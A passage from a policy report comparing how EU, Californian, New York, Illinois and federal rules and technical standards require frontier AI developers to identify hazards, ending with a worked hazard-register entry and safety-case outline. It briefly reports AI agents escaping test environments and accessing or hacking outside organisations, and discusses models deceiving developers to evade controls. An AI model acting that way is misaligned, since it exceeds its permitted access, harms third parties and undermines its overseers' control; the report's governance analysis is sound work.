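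It still falls short of a structured method because it doesn't specify which questions analysts should ask about which parts of a system. Two companies could both follow the process faithfully and ask almost none of the same questions. The measures on identification, scenarios, modelling and estimation do not name STPA, HAZOP, fault trees or any other hazard-analysis technique. Their examples are mostly ways of gathering information, such as literature reviews, expert panels, forecasts and incident databases, or ways of testing a model.

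The Code is more demanding about modelling. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary places the state of the art beyond best practice, which it defines as what developers accept as best, so a company can't defend a weak method by saying its competitors use it too. The AI Office could use this clause to challenge weak methods, but researchers have not agreed on which risk models are best, and a company could probably defend several. The Code also requires state-of-the-art methods for estimating risks, but not for identifying them. A developer can still express its estimate in a single word, such as "moderate".

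Samwald and colleagues had little basis for making a structured method compulsory, because nobody had compared structured methods with ordinary workshops on a frontier model. The chapter leaves the choice of method open, describes finding the most effective methods as "an evolving challenge" and encourages developers to improve on existing ones.

Signatories must also keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk assessments, and of their reasons for relying on a particular method, so that they can give this information to the AI Office on request. This duty is less prominent but may be more useful to the critics, because the information is close to the working papers that could settle whether developers' unpublished exercises are as structured as the Frontier Model Forum says. However, the company may compile it after the request arrives, and an account written a year later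 would be weaker evidence than notes made at the time.

### What has the Commission done with its powers?

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

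The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that the requests focused on how developers secure their models, allow independent testing and monitor models after release. Those subjects do not include how developers find hazards, but developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55, and these may have asked how they find hazards.

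The Commission also had specific incidents to ask about. In July, shortly before its powers began, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026) noted in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall over specific incidents.

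In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient and sent them requests for information. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. Under the Code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

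Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission's strongest powers reach a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, pointed out that the AI Act is a product law, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market. A regulator can't easily recall a model that nobody has released. The Code gives some support to each side. It covers a model's whole life, including development, but requires the full assessment only before release and after certain later changes. Before the first full assessment, a company might have run only the lighter tests that the Code allows.

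So far, the Commission is known mainly to have sent developers questions and warnings under these powers. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubted that even a market restriction would prevent a repeat, since a company can say it has shut down the offending model and switched to another. Four months is not long for a new regulator, and requesting documents is an ordinary way to begin, but the Commission has not yet shown publicly that it will reject a risk assessment because the developer didn't search thoroughly enough for risks.

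The companies that signed the Code also meet the AI Office in a Signatory Taskforce. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the Office explained how studying the use of released models can improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, in which a developer reserves the right to proceed if a competitor deploys a potentially unsafe system.

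Such clauses are hard to reconcile with the Code, which lets a company proceed only if the risks from its own model are acceptable. Anthropic made a related argument when it dropped its promise to keep its risks acceptable regardless of what its competitors did. The AI Office told the taskforce that developers should use the clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. In doing so, it conceded that a competitor's behaviour can sometimes be relevant.

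### What SB 53 makes developers publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, is shorter and relies much more on publication. It applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the European threshold. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

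SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
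- evading the control of its developer or user

The hospital example probably falls outside this definition, however many patients die, because a human is in charge throughout. The criminal obtains instructions from the model and carries out the attack himself. The European Code covers the same case under "cyber offence", which includes making large attacks easier for malicious people. Most Californian developers assess this risk anyway, but SB 53 gives them no clear reason to. The European Code also requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in the Californian definition.

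A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applying safeguards, using outside assessors, responding to incidents and incorporating national and international standards. Another is risk from the company's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

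When the company releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report. A large developer must also summarise in it any assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. These summaries are one of the law's better features, because the incidents of summer 2026 began inside companies' own tests, and California can ask about such tests without first deciding whether a model is on the market.

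The company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. If it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its risks or breaks its own framework, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

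None of this prescribes a way to find hazards. The closest of the ten subjects concerns the thresholds a company uses to "identify and assess" whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. This covers the search for dangerous capabilities, but the statute has already specified the catastrophes. A developer could probably comply by writing that six experts meet every spring to discuss what might go wrong, as long as they do meet. SB 53 does not clearly require the company to disclose what the experts ask, which is what critics wanted to know.

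The law also defines the incidents that developers must report narrowly. Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's computers and injures nobody may fit none of these categories. Developers must report a qualifying incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

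### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already agreed with legislators to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she complained the act would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed a version much closer to SB 53. The amended act requires large frontier developers to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

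The remaining differences are mostly about supervision. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists additions on incident response, disclosure of ownership, penalties and regulatory oversight. Under the terms Hochul announced in December 2025, developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

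New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, which could matter more than the shorter deadline. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, which are used to explaining their risk models to officials. If the office's powers extend to the content of frameworks, it could require developers to explain how they search for hazards, without the need for another law. The office has not yet used its powers because the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

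Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the act uses California's thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue, and defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same way. The state's emergency management agency will administer the act. Developers must publish their safety practices, report significant incidents and give employees a confidential way to raise concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

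Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an audit of the developer's compliance. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins. The audits should make it harder for a company to publish one framework and follow another. Whether they also improve hazard identification depends on what the company's framework requires. If a company promises an annual workshop in its framework, an auditor can confirm that the workshop took place but has no obvious standard for calling it inadequate. California has also considered bills on independent checks, including SB 813 and AB 1405.

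### The federal order of June 2026

The United States has no comparable federal statute. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, argues that the administration has in practice created a licensing system for AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers did not regain access until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

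The argument is strong. A licence is permission a company needs before it can sell something, and a developer that has watched the government take a competitor's models off the market has good reason to seek permission first, whatever the order calls the arrangement. But one forced withdrawal and one request hardly amount to a licensing system, and a licensing authority would normally tell applicants what they have to prove. In November 2026 The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials ask how a developer looked for hazards or only run their own tests.

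The table compares the federal arrangement with the four laws.

| Law | Who is covered | Must developers identify hazards? | Is a method prescribed? | Who sees the result? | What happens on breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Yes: under the Code, four compulsory risks and a search for others | No, only a "structured process" | The AI Office sees the full report, and the public may get a summary | Fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; restriction, withdrawal or recall |
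| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Not expressly; they describe how they assess dangerous capabilities | No | The public sees the framework and summaries, and a state office gets summaries on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | Largely as in California | No, but a state office can write rules | The public and the state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
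| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | Largely as in California | No | The public, the state and, from 2028, an auditor | Fines, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Developers that take part | No published requirement | None published | The federal government | No licence to lose, but officials have used export controls |

### Is transparency a good place to start?

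The best case for the Californian approach is *Trust but Verify*, a report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that because AI changes so quickly, legislators who act early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, requires them to disclose what they did, and gives public bodies some power to check. Several contributors have first-hand knowledge of the subject, and some have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the Californian office that receives the reports.

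Their argument is stronger because no one has compared the methods. If California had required STPA in 2025, companies might have hired consultants to fill in the tables and learned very little. A law that leaves the method open also lets one company try STPA while another tries risk modelling, and regulators can learn from both.

But they can learn from both only if the companies say what they tried. The main weakness of SB 53 as a source of evidence about hazard identification is that a summary of an assessment and its results can be accurate and still leave out how the company chose what to assess. The European Code handles this better, since the AI Office receives a description of the company's search for hazards. The public usually doesn't, so independent researchers can't compare companies' searches.

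A second weakness is that SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its own framework but not for writing an unambitious one, so a cautious lawyer would advise promising less. In 2026, after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to make "a compelling case" about unlisted threats. The company gave other reasons for rewriting its policy, so the timing does not prove that the law caused the change. Still, any law that enforces voluntary promises will tend to discourage specific ones unless it also sets a minimum.

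The fines are unlikely to offset this. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million in Europe, or 3% of revenue, and $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005%. Such a company has more to fear from the embarrassment of a public case or the loss of customers than from the fine.

Other critics think disclosure is too slow for the danger. After the summer's incidents, Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that current safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate". The incidents show that publishing a framework did not keep test agents away from other people's computers. They are weaker evidence that regulators should prescribe a method, because the European rules were already more demanding than California's and the same companies were subject to both. OpenAI's missing report from May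 also suggests that regulators need to do more to enforce existing duties.

Singer and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They call SB 53 a first step, and they want California to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure developers report enough about serious incidents. For now, the state depends heavily on what companies tell it. Outsiders will also find California's enforcement hard to follow, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the emergency office's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

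The case for transparency first is therefore a convincing argument against requiring one particular technique, but it does not justify letting developers withhold which technique they used, or whether they used one at all. Developers already have that information, and without it legislators will be no better able in a few years to decide whether to require a particular method.

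## What do technical standards ask for, and do they fit general-purpose models?

When legislators don't specify a method, they often expect technical standards to supply the detail. These are rules or guidelines that experts agree on by consensus and a recognised body approves. For AI, the main international bodies are ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish joint standards labelled ISO/IEC. Their main standards on AI risk date from 2023, and the experts who drafted them mostly had in mind systems narrower than general-purpose models, such as a program that ranks job applicants.

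### How a voluntary standard gains force

A standard doesn't become mandatory just because ISO publishes it. Companies adopt some standards out of self-interest. A railway, for example, needs the same track gauge as its neighbours to run trains on their lines. Companies have less reason to adopt safety standards, because much of the benefit goes to other people. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, therefore expect companies to need another motive, such as pressure from regulators or customers, or concern for their reputation.

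A law can require companies to follow a standard, but the AI Act only gives them an incentive to do so. If a company follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that the Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that the company meets the corresponding duties. A company can instead interpret the law for itself, but it then gets no such presumption, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* explains. Most companies will probably prefer following the standard to arguing that they comply in some other way.

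Customers and insurers can have a similar effect. A hospital group might buy only from certified AI companies, and an insurer might charge uncertified ones more. Such pressure works best when a few large buyers dominate a market, as when a supermarket chain dictates terms to its suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi expect it to work less well for AI, because a few developers sell to customers in almost every industry and no single customer has much power over them.

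### What the existing standards ask for

ISO/IEC 23894 applies the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI. ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, describes ISO/IEC 23894 as guidance that any organisation can customise. Ziosi and colleagues summarise its recommendations for identifying risks in their 2026 survey of open problems. An annex lists possible sources of risk, such as a complex environment, hardware problems and a lack of transparency. To work out what could happen, a team can consult incident reports on similar systems, market data, usability studies and experts inside and outside the organisation. The team also considers whether its existing controls could fail.

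The advice on controls would have helped the developer in the hospital example, whose filter may have stopped working after further training. A team that recorded the filter as a control would have had a reason to ask what could weaken it, but would have had to think of retraining without help from the standard.

The AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is also voluntary. An organisation that follows it documents a system's purpose, stakeholders and intended setting, then considers the system's effects on individuals, communities and society. In 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that highlights misuse and unsafe repurposing.

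ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard. It covers how an organisation runs its AI work as a whole, including its objectives, responsibilities and expertise. Risk management is one part of this. The standard requires a process for assessing AI risks but leaves the organisation to design it.

This guidance fits general-purpose models badly because much of it starts from a system's intended use. A company that sells software for reading X-rays can describe that use in a paragraph and then ask how things could go wrong, but a developer can't do this for a model that customers use for law, chemistry and children's stories. Ziosi and colleagues say that risk managers must therefore look beyond intended uses to foreseeable misuse, but that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature.

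The standards also call for each organisation to know its role. Under ISO/IEC 42001, a company works out whether it is, for example, a producer, provider or customer of an AI system. With frontier models, one company may be both producer and provider, while another adapts the model and sells it on. In the earlier example, where an outside company sold access to the model without a filter, the developer could regard the filter as the seller's job, and the seller could assume that the developer had made the model safe. Ziosi and colleagues warn of such blind spots where one organisation's system becomes part of another's.

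### What a certificate shows about a model

Of these three documents, only ISO/IEC 42001 is meant for certification. Roberts and Ziosi name Anthropic among the companies that have begun to use it, but the experts they interviewed said few companies adopt international AI standards.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example earned the certificate. Customers could reasonably conclude that it had a process for assessing risks, that named people were responsible for that process, and that an auditor had found it in working order. The certificate would not be evidence that the filter worked, that the list of hazards was complete, or that anyone had tested the version on sale. If the developer's own procedure treated better-worded answers as a minor change, the developer could release the retrained model behind the old filter without breaking that procedure.

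Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that certifying models would work, because developers change their models so often that a certificate could soon lose its value. They thought it might be better to certify organisations. This is more practical, but customers learn less about the product they are buying.

### Standards have a process, frameworks have a list

The 2026 survey and an October 2025 memo, both from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, examine the fit more closely. The memo, *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025), compares the frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and related standards. The table gives the memo's main findings on risk identification.

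| | Risk management standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| What they set out | Procedures for finding risks, with no fixed list | A fixed list of risks, with little on how the company found them |
| Meaning of "risk" | Defined, though differently in different standards | Usually implicit; OpenAI refers to the risk a model adds to a baseline |
| Breadth of the search | Sources, events and effects on different groups | Some companies call their process "holistic" without explaining the word |
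| Limits of knowledge | Part of the exercise | Companies tend not to mention them |
| Techniques | General standards name few, but separate ones describe HAZOP, fault trees and others | Threat modelling and red-teaming, with few details of how these reveal risks |

The last row is the most relevant to the criticism that developers name no method. A developer could follow ISO/IEC 23894 and still hold an ordinary workshop, because the standard does not require a particular technique. The specialised standards do give instructions, but according to the memo, researchers have hardly explored whether those techniques work on frontier AI, especially for finding new risks.

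The name of a technique may not tell outsiders why a developer used it. Companies often say that red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would, uncovers new risks, but they also use it to check whether safeguards hold. Ziosi and colleagues want developers to explain what each technique contributes to finding risks and how they derived the listed risks from it. A developer that did so would largely answer Mylius's complaint.

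The memo also recommends that developers set criteria for which risks are in scope, and gives measurability, which OpenAI already requires, as an example. Like Meta's requirement that testers be able to simulate a scenario, this could exclude poorly understood risks, although the memo also asks developers to account for emerging risks and uncertainty. It would be safer to record such risks and state that nobody can measure them.

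Companies' frameworks are stronger than the general standards in some respects. They include triggers for deeper testing, testing by outsiders and channels for reporting incidents, all of which are rare or missing in the standards. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), a response to a planned American standard on testing AI, the Frontier Model Forum argues that the frameworks also often involve far more sophisticated threat modelling than risk management for other AI. That may be true, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely publish the resulting threat models, so outsiders have little to compare.

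Like the SaferAI scores, the memo covers only what companies publish, and most of the frameworks it examined have since changed. Several of its contributors work for standards organisations or for SaferAI, so they may be inclined to favour standards. But the contrast between a process and a list depends little on their views, because anyone can check it against the texts.

### Where frontier practice conflicts with older risk management

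In their 2026 survey, Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems by cause: experts disagree on an answer, frontier AI conflicts with established risk management, or companies don't apply what experts already agree on. They attribute only one of the five problems listed under risk identification to poor application. By that count, telling developers to follow existing standards more carefully would leave most of these problems unsolved.

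The problem of poor application is that companies focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and pay less systematic attention to how people get access to it and what they connect it to. The unfiltered service is a hazard of access, and testing the model's abilities would not reveal that another company sells the model without a filter.

Existing techniques are also poor at capturing complex interactions and unknown risks. Teams following the standards are supposed to learn from past incidents, but some of the worst AI harms have no precedent, and incident databases built on voluntary reports tend to over-represent events that attracted publicity. Developers also have to predict consequences early, but many harms appear only after other companies have built the model into their products.

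The remaining problem is that people do not agree on how to judge whether controls work. A chemical engineer can look up decades of records on relief valves, but many AI safeguards are only a few years old, so a team that lists a filter as a control has much less reason to rely on it.

The survey's discussion of risk criteria describes another conflict, which also affects identification. Safety engineers normally estimate a system's total risk before and after controls. Many AI developers instead use marginal risk, the amount a model adds to a baseline such as what people can do without AI, the company's previous model or a competitor's current one. There is a reasonable case for this, since a model that repeats information found in library books does little extra harm.

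A moving baseline can hide growing risk. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level. Ziosi and colleagues cite other researchers who compare this to a frog in slowly heating water. A company that applies the test while compiling its list may also leave out a hazard because a competitor's model already poses it. NOPSEMA's warning about deleting hazards that seem well controlled applies here too. The company could keep the hazard on the list and note that its own model adds little risk.

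### What standards bodies are writing now

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, no harmonised European standard covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the Commission had not requested one by then. The Commission points developers to the Code of Practice, and its *General FAQ* describes codes and standards as similar practical tools. However, only a harmonised standard creates the legal presumption of conformity.

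The standards being drafted cover "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category in the Act. The Commission requested them in May 2023 from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies then shortened their procedures and asked that a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several members of the technical committee thought the shortened procedures could undermine consensus.

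The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, more than three years after the request. It covers quality management at organisations that provide AI systems, and the rest are still in development. The delay is one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are made. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reported that the Commission has also proposed cutting the average time to produce a European standard from six years to four, which is about as long as ChatGPT has been public.

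International work has begun on standards for generative AI, a broader subject than frontier models. Genorma's *ISO/IEC NP TS 25568*, a catalogue entry, describes proposed guidance on identifying, analysing and treating the risks of generative systems. A ballot on that guidance opened in October 2024. A proposal on the website of BIS, India's standards body, says that existing standards have gaps and that none defines who is responsible for which generative AI risks. Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarks and red-teaming. An international committee considered it in April 2026, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). Better testing would help developers more with measuring known dangers than with finding new ones.

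The closest match is INCITS 594, an American project. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced it in June as a framework for the unique risks of frontier AI, covering the whole risk management process. The Frontier Model Forum supports the project.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also considered forming a self-regulatory body to set safety standards, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) compares the planned body to FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under government supervision. In October the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier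 AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions unanswered.

### Is it too early for a standard?

The case for waiting is that a committee can only write down what people know, and nobody has yet compared the methods. If a committee had standardised the frameworks of early 2025, it might have made fixed capability thresholds compulsory shortly before Anthropic rewrote its policy. ISO reviews its standards every five years, so a mistake could go uncorrected for years. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the British government's AI Security Institute also favours developing good practice with companies first, and thinks this could inform formal standards later.

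But until a standard exists, each company decides for itself what counts as an adequate search. The Code of Practice requires "state-of-the-art" risk modelling without an agreed reference to measure it against, and auditors in Illinois will have a similar difficulty from 2028. If public bodies wait, an organisation set up by the largest developers may write the first standard, based on what those developers already do.

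Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, take a position between these. They recommend that formal bodies such as ISO handle "trailing-edge" matters, meaning well-established problems and general procedures, and leave "leading-edge" techniques to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI institutes. An ISO standard takes 18 to 36 months, and trying to include more people can add to this when newcomers reopen settled questions. ISO has faster procedures, but Roberts and Ziosi warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the resulting standard. One interviewee contrasted well-paid industry experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

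Their case study was bias in language models. Countries disagree about what fairness means, and one participant said that a rule of thumb from American discrimination law would be illegal to apply in Britain. Consensus on the goal should be easier to reach for catastrophic risks, since almost everyone agrees that criminals should not shut down hospitals. But the techniques change just as quickly as they do for bias.

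This division of labour suggests standardising what companies record before standardising which technique they use. A committee can require a company to record its method without knowing whether STPA works better than a workshop. Safety engineers long ago settled most of what such a record needs. The 2026 survey says that a risk register should document the risks, the scope of the exercise, its assumptions, the methods used and later changes. Comparable records from several companies would also provide some evidence for a later standard on technique.

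A company could still meet a standard for records by perfectly documenting a poor search for hazards. The records would make the poor search visible, but somebody else would have to object to it. A badly designed template could also entrench current practice as firmly as a compulsory technique would. If the template has headings for weapons and cyberattacks, teams will fill in those headings and stop. Teams would be more likely to find unexpected hazards if they had to record which parts of the system they examined, what they asked about each and what they excluded.

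INCITS 594 looks like the natural place to try this, since its scope already includes identification and the work is at an early stage. At ISO's usual pace, a committee that started on even a modest standard in January 2027 would finish between mid-2028 and the beginning of 2030. Anyone who wants these records sooner will need a law, a regulator's request or a company's decision to publish them.

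## What could developers be required to disclose?

The smallest useful disclosure would be one sentence on how a company analyzes hazards. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius recommends that developers describe, or at least cite, their hazard analysis method in their safety frameworks so that outsiders can better judge their claims about risk. A company could do this without changing how it works. For example, a company that relies on workshops could write that ten employees meet twice a year with no set questions. Most companies would be embarrassed to publish that, so some would probably improve their workshops first.

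Once outsiders know the method, they can look up its weaknesses. A reader who learns that a company uses HAZOP can ask how the team described the intended use of a model that people use for almost anything. But the name doesn't tell her which parts of the system the team examined, or how carefully. A regulator that wanted to know could choose between three amounts of detail:

- the method alone
- the method, with what the team examined, what it left out and what it found
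- the full analysis, with the evidence behind every answer

Disclosing the full analysis would let a second team repeat the work, but few outsiders would read it and parts of it would help attackers. A summary of scope, exclusions and results, which might fill a few pages for each model, is enough for an outsider to find omissions, so it is the best basis for a public requirement.

Carlucci and colleagues show one way to decide what such a summary needs. When they reconstructed a generic AI company's controls from public documents, they recorded about 50 incomplete or inconsistent items. Wherever the company's stated plan depended on something they could not verify, they proposed requiring its disclosure.

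Companies could make these disclosures in system cards, the technical reports they publish with new models. California already accepts system cards if they contain what SB 53 requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing the law, so it has some room to ask for more detail.

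### One hazard, written out

The table shows an invented entry for the hospital example, in which a developer retrains its model and releases it behind a filter tested on the earlier version. The probabilities come from the worked calculation in the methods section.

| Field | Invented entry | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Method | STPA, applied to 14 decisions about releasing and running the model | STPA has no separate step for finding new kinds of loss, and the company names no other method |
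| System boundary | The model, its filter and the company's own service | Another company sells the same model, and its service is outside the boundary |
| Losses considered | Patients go untreated because hospital computers fail | A water supplier could ask about attacks on other essential services |
| People consulted | Six of the company's security staff and two outside testers | Nobody who runs a hospital network took part |
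| Hazard found | The model gives a user working instructions for attacking hospital networks | The wording leaves out a model that carries out the attack itself |
| Hazard excluded, and why | Sudden withdrawal of the model from hospitals that use it for defence: "a commercial matter" | A hospital could explain why the reason is wrong |
| Scenarios | An attacker finds wording that the filter misses; retraining weakens the filter | In both scenarios, the request passes through the filter |
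| Estimate without safeguards | 0.1 major losses a year (range 0.01 to 0.9), from staff judgement | Nobody outside the company gave a figure |
| Safeguard for this hazard | The filter, which missed 20 of 400 test attacks on version 4.1 in March | The company is selling version 4.2 |
| Remaining risk | 0.005 a year (range 0.0002 to 0.135), against a limit of 0.01 | The top of the range is more than 13 times the limit |
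| Accepted by | Head of product, 20 March | The person who accepted the risk is also responsible for the launch |
| Review triggers | A new capability level or a reported attack | Retraining is a scenario but not a trigger |
| Change log | 2 April: retrained for better-worded answers, now version 4.2 | Nobody repeated the test or the acceptance afterwards |

The most serious fault is that the company tested a different model from the one it sells. A reader would notice this only by comparing the dates and version numbers in two rows. Checking the arithmetic alone would not reveal it, because the estimates imply that the filter stops 95% of attacks, which exactly matches the test result.

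Companies are most likely to leave out the row on exclusions, because it records decisions that may later look foolish. It is also the only row where outsiders can see which dangers the company considered and dismissed.

The last few rows address gaps in what companies publish now. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions of their frameworks. They point out that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat without a change log and reasons. They also scored companies on whether they had a named executive in charge of risk. The median score was zero, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, in safety engineering somebody is responsible for each remaining risk and decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

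A real company would probably not publish an entry with so many visible faults. It might make the model safer by repeating the filter test first, or it might just delete the version numbers, leaving the model no safer. A disclosure rule therefore has to specify which fields developers must fill in and how exact the entries must be.

### What a safety case adds

The invented entry describes a hazard but contains no argument that the company can safely release the model. Companies in several other industries make that argument in a safety case. Britain's AI Security Institute says a developer needs a precise claim explaining what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim.

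People tend to skip the argument that links the evidence to the claim. Suppose a developer claims that its service will cause fewer than 0.01 major losses a year through computer intrusion, and its evidence is that the filter stopped 380 of 400 test attacks. This result supports the claim only if the testers were about as skilled as real criminals, they tested the version on sale, and every request passes through the filter. Each condition is a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. If the developer did not test the version on sale, its safety case fails, however well the filter scored.

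*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three researchers at the University of York, criticizes a published template for AI safety cases for attaching evidence directly to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to explain why the evidence was sufficient.

A list of hazards supplies most of the smaller claims. Mylius describes a pattern for building a safety case from an STPA, which would look roughly like this for the hospital example:

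1. The company can safely release this version on its own service.
2. This is true if the release causes none of the listed losses, such as patients going untreated.
3. The release will not cause those losses if the company prevents every listed hazard, including the model giving out attack instructions.
4. The company prevents that hazard if nobody takes any of the listed unsafe actions, such as authorising an untested version.
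5. Nobody will take those actions if the company has dealt with each listed cause.
6. Records show that it has. For example, the release system rejected a retrained copy of the model.

If an incident disproves one of these statements, the company can trace which others depended on it. But steps 2 to 5 cover only what the company has listed, so the safety case also needs evidence about how it compiled its lists.

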